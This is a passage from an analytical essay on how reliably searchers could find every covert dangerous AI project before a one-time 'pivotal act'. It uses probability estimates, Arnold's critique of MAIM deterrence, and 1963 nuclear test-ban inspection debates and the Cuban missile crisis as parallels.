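Sites that are merely harder to find cause the same error. Suppose there are 30 ordinary sites, which each source has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 well-hidden ones, which each source has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each list will contain 31 sites, and about 25 sites will be on both. The formula then gives an estimate of 38 sites in all, which would mean the searcher has missed one or two, when the searcher has actually missed 13.

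A government that wants to conceal a site will try to keep it out of every source, so this error is likely in the cases that matter most. Two public catalogues of data centres would be an especially poor pair, because both would probably draw on the same company announcements and news reports. Satellite images and chip sales records are a better pair, because a site can be missing from each for different reasons.

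Mistakes in matching the lists can instead make the estimate too high. If analysts don't recognise four of the shared sites because the owner used another company's name, they will count 20 in common and estimate 60 sites instead of 50.

The searcher can check the first estimate of 50 sites against a third source. Suppose informants name ten sites, and only six are among the 46 already found. That suggests the searcher has found about 60% of all sites and the total is closer to 77. Ten sites are a small sample, but the searcher should then stop trusting the first estimate.

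### What it means to find nothing

Sometimes a search turns up no secret project at all. If *p* is the chance that one exists before the search, and *d* is the chance that the search would detect it, the chance that one exists after a search finds nothing is

*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

A searcher who thinks there is a 30% chance of a secret project would expect to find one in 30 of 100 such situations if the search were perfect. A search with an 80% chance of detection would expose 24 of those projects and find nothing in the other 76 situations. Six of those 76 would still have a project, so finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 30% to 8%. If the search has only a 50% chance of detection, finding nothing lowers it to 18%. Getting it below 1% takes a detection rate of about 98%.

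If a second search with an independent 80% chance of detection found nothing new, the 8% would fall to under 2%. A second team that looks at the same photographs with the same assumptions will tend to miss the same things, so finding nothing new would add little evidence that the list is complete.

The result depends heavily on *d*, which is usually someone's judgement, like AI Futures Project's estimate of around a 10% chance that a covert project succeeds undetected. In 1963, American officials tried to be more systematic about secret nuclear tests. According to *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, they divided the problem into four probabilities: that instruments would detect the explosion, that analysts would distinguish it from other events, that inspectors would choose an area that included the test site, and that the inspectors would then recognise that a test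 had taken place there.

The overall chance of success is the product of the four probabilities. If each is 90%, the search succeeds 66% of the time, but if each is 80%, it succeeds only 41%. An AI search has similar steps. A source must record something unusual, analysts must notice it among thousands of harmless sites, and somebody must reach the right building and understand what its computers are doing. Dividing the problem into steps at least shows which one is weakest.

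Splitting the problem into four probabilities doesn't necessarily supply their values. Smith describes a Pentagon official, Barber, who promised to examine each probability in turn but didn't, mainly because the last one depended on how far the Russians would help the inspectors. Barber still concluded that six to eight inspections a year would be satisfactory.

### The price of catching nearly everything

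Suppose a searcher has 10,000 candidate sites, ten of which are real projects. A test that catches 95% of real projects and flags 1% of innocent sites will flag nine or ten real ones and about 100 innocent ones. Each flagged site has about a 9% chance of being a real project, and there is a 60% chance that the test flags all ten.

If the searcher loosened the test so that it caught 99.5% of real projects but wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, the chance of flagging all ten real projects would rise to 95%, but there would be about 500 false alarms. Inspectors would have to make 400 more visits. An actor that attacked every flagged site would hit about fifty innocent sites for each real one, including some in countries that had no dangerous project and might retaliate.

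Fear of extinction can tempt people to accept any number of false alarms. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. Even a small chance of extinction deserves a lot of weight, but most of the attacks in this example would prevent nothing, and a war that followed from them could also kill a great many people.

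### How a list ages

A complete list can become incomplete between the search and the time the actor uses it. If the list is complete on 1 January and new dangerous projects start at random, at an average of two a year, the chance that it is still complete is 85% after a month, 37% after six months and 14% after a year.

Existing projects also expand and move. If each of twenty projects has a 10% chance per year of adding or moving to a site the searcher doesn't know about, the chance that none has done so after six months is about 35%. When the risk of new projects is included, the chance that the list is still complete falls to about 13%.

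Parts of the list are already old when the search ends. If checking a country takes a year at a steady pace, the information is six months old on average on the last day, and a company may have opened a site in the first district since analysts looked there. As algorithms improve, sites that analysts left out as too small may start to matter. An actor would therefore need to keep checking the whole list until it acts, without alerting its rivals.

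Waiting can still make sense. Suppose a leader thinks the list has a 60% chance of being complete, and that another month of searching would raise this to 70% but carry a 5% risk of a rival finishing a dangerous system. Waiting then gives a 0.95 × 70% ≈ 67% chance of acting in time on a complete list, which is better than 60%. If a second month, with the same risk, would raise the chance only from 70% to 72%, waiting again would give about 68%, so it would be better to act after the first month. In practice, the leader would be guessing all of these numbers.

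### Arnold's objection to deterrence

States face a similar choice between waiting and attacking under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for deterrence through threats of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't see each other's progress well enough for the plan to be stable.

He gives four reasons. States mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are unreliable guides to progress because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data could matter as much. Progress may come in sudden jumps that outpace the spies. The work is spread over many companies and sites, including at least a dozen American developers of frontier models. Spying may also provoke a rival, which can't easily tell whether the spies want to monitor its research or steal it.

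In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage its AI projects, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service. In his example of a miss, American agencies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design. A government that fears a miss may attack on weak evidence. Its rival can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack even sooner.

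His best evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had cost much less to develop than American frontier models. But DeepSeek was hardly a secret company, so the case shows that a government can have every project on its list and still be badly misinformed about how far one has got.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM, and that without cooperation the race would push states towards early or mistaken attacks. MAIM would add inspections, continuing talks about what each side will not tolerate, and escalating responses that start with mild sabotage. They also think a threat can deter without a precise threshold, and point out that the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid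 without saying exactly what would trigger a response.

They expect states to have months or years to respond to a sudden jump. If the jump took only days, as another critic of MAIM suggests, they would want states to set an earlier limit with a wider safety margin.

The reply is a fair defence of MAIM if the alternative is having no plan. The ladder also makes false alarms less harmful, because a state that misreads a cloud computing project can start with a limited disruption and learn from the response. But the reply doesn't show that states will be able to see enough, and Arnold notes that some of the AI-assisted verification MAIM depends on doesn't exist yet. An actor planning a single decisive act against all its rivals has the same poor visibility, and any mild first step would warn them.

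### Three inspections or seven

Governments have previously had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, as in the 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. Negotiators discussed inspections because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable.

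According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), William Foster, the chief American negotiator, expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might rule out as many as half. He believed the Soviet Union could probably get away with one small test or perhaps a few, but not with a meaningful series. The same document reports that an American laboratory needed six or eight tests to develop one new device into a weapon of even limited effectiveness.

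We can use these figures to roughly compare the two offers. Suppose 25 suspicious events remain each year, and inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise a test when they visit the right place.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 58% |
| 7 | 28% | 90% |

The difference between three and seven was therefore real, but whether a 58% chance of exposure is enough to deter a government depends on how much it would gain from the tests and how much it would suffer if other countries caught it.

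American officials disagreed about how many inspections were enough, and the number they asked for kept falling. According to Tubby in *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, the United States asked for eight to ten in December 1962. Soviet negotiators claimed that an American ambassador had mentioned two to four in October 1962, which the Americans denied. By February 1963 Foster personally thought six would do. Daley describes the numbers as political judgements, which is right about the final choice but leaves out the better seismology that explains some of the decline.

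In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, looked for a formula that both sides could accept. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, with no more than four in any one year, and another 10 in the Kuriles, with no more than three in any one year. Khrushchev could have said that he had kept to an average of three a year for the country as a whole, and the Americans could have carried out as many as seven in a single year.

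The Soviet leader withdrew his offer of inspections on 15 July. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the American and British negotiators told him they would accept a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries could detect tests in those three environments from a distance.

A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of a complete ban made good use of this possibility. The effect was real, but its importance depended on the geology and on whether anyone could dig such a cavity unnoticed. Daley recounts that opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be. He expects similar arguments about how large a secret training run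 an AI agreement must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Ankit Panda and James McKeon, 2026) warns designers of AI verification against planning for the worst case. It observes that governments find extreme scenarios harder to set aside when the possible consequences are worse, and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for timely detection of the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material (eight kilograms for plutonium), and its inspectors don't try to account for every gram.

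### Doubt in a one-time act

American officials could tolerate some doubt in 1963 because a single missed test would have changed little. To gain much, a country would have had to cheat repeatedly without being detected, and Foster noted that any country could leave the treaty if others resumed testing. An actor trying to stop every rival at once has none of these protections.

The Cuban missile crisis is a closer parallel, because American leaders considered striking the Soviet missiles in Cuba even though they knew they hadn't found them all. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Kennedy's advisers told him on 21 October 1962 that the known missiles were probably no more than 60% of those on the island. Six aircraft would attack each known launcher, but General Maxwell Taylor said the best the armed forces could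 offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles, or probably no more than 54% of the total. The planners also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons.

Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, recalled in Time that the air commander expected to destroy the great majority of the missiles in Cuba but thought that "one or two or five" might be left. McNamara believed that no president would knowingly take that risk, and that this decided the choice of a blockade. Minutes reproduced in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) show that other considerations mattered too, including relations with allies and the danger that a sudden attack would lead to general war. Kennedy knew that waiting was also risky, because more missiles would become operational during a blockade.

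Taylor had warned on 16 October that an attack would have to be a continuous series of strikes to keep weapons from reappearing (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*). An attack on AI projects would probably have to continue too, because their staff could start again elsewhere.

Kennedy could afford to reject the strike because he had a reasonable alternative. People who favour a pivotal act generally think that they have none. Let *c* be the chance that the list is complete and the act works, *m* the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the act misses a project, and *n* the chance of avoiding it without the act. Counting only the risk of an AI catastrophe, the act is worthwhile if

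*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m* > *n*.

With *c* at 36% and *m* at 10%, the left side is about 42%. Someone who thinks the world has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe without the act should reject it. Someone who puts that chance near zero, as Yudkowsky does, should accept it, even with a far less complete list. The two could agree on every detail of the search and still disagree about whether to act. Including the harm to innocent sites and the risk of war would raise the standard for both.

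Whoever plans a one-time act must therefore still judge how much doubt to accept, but different people make that judgement. The test ban needed the agreement of rival governments and a two-thirds vote in the American Senate, after months of public argument about what inspectors might miss. A company or government preparing a pivotal act would have to decide in secret, because every rival could learn from a published list which projects it had found and which it had missed.
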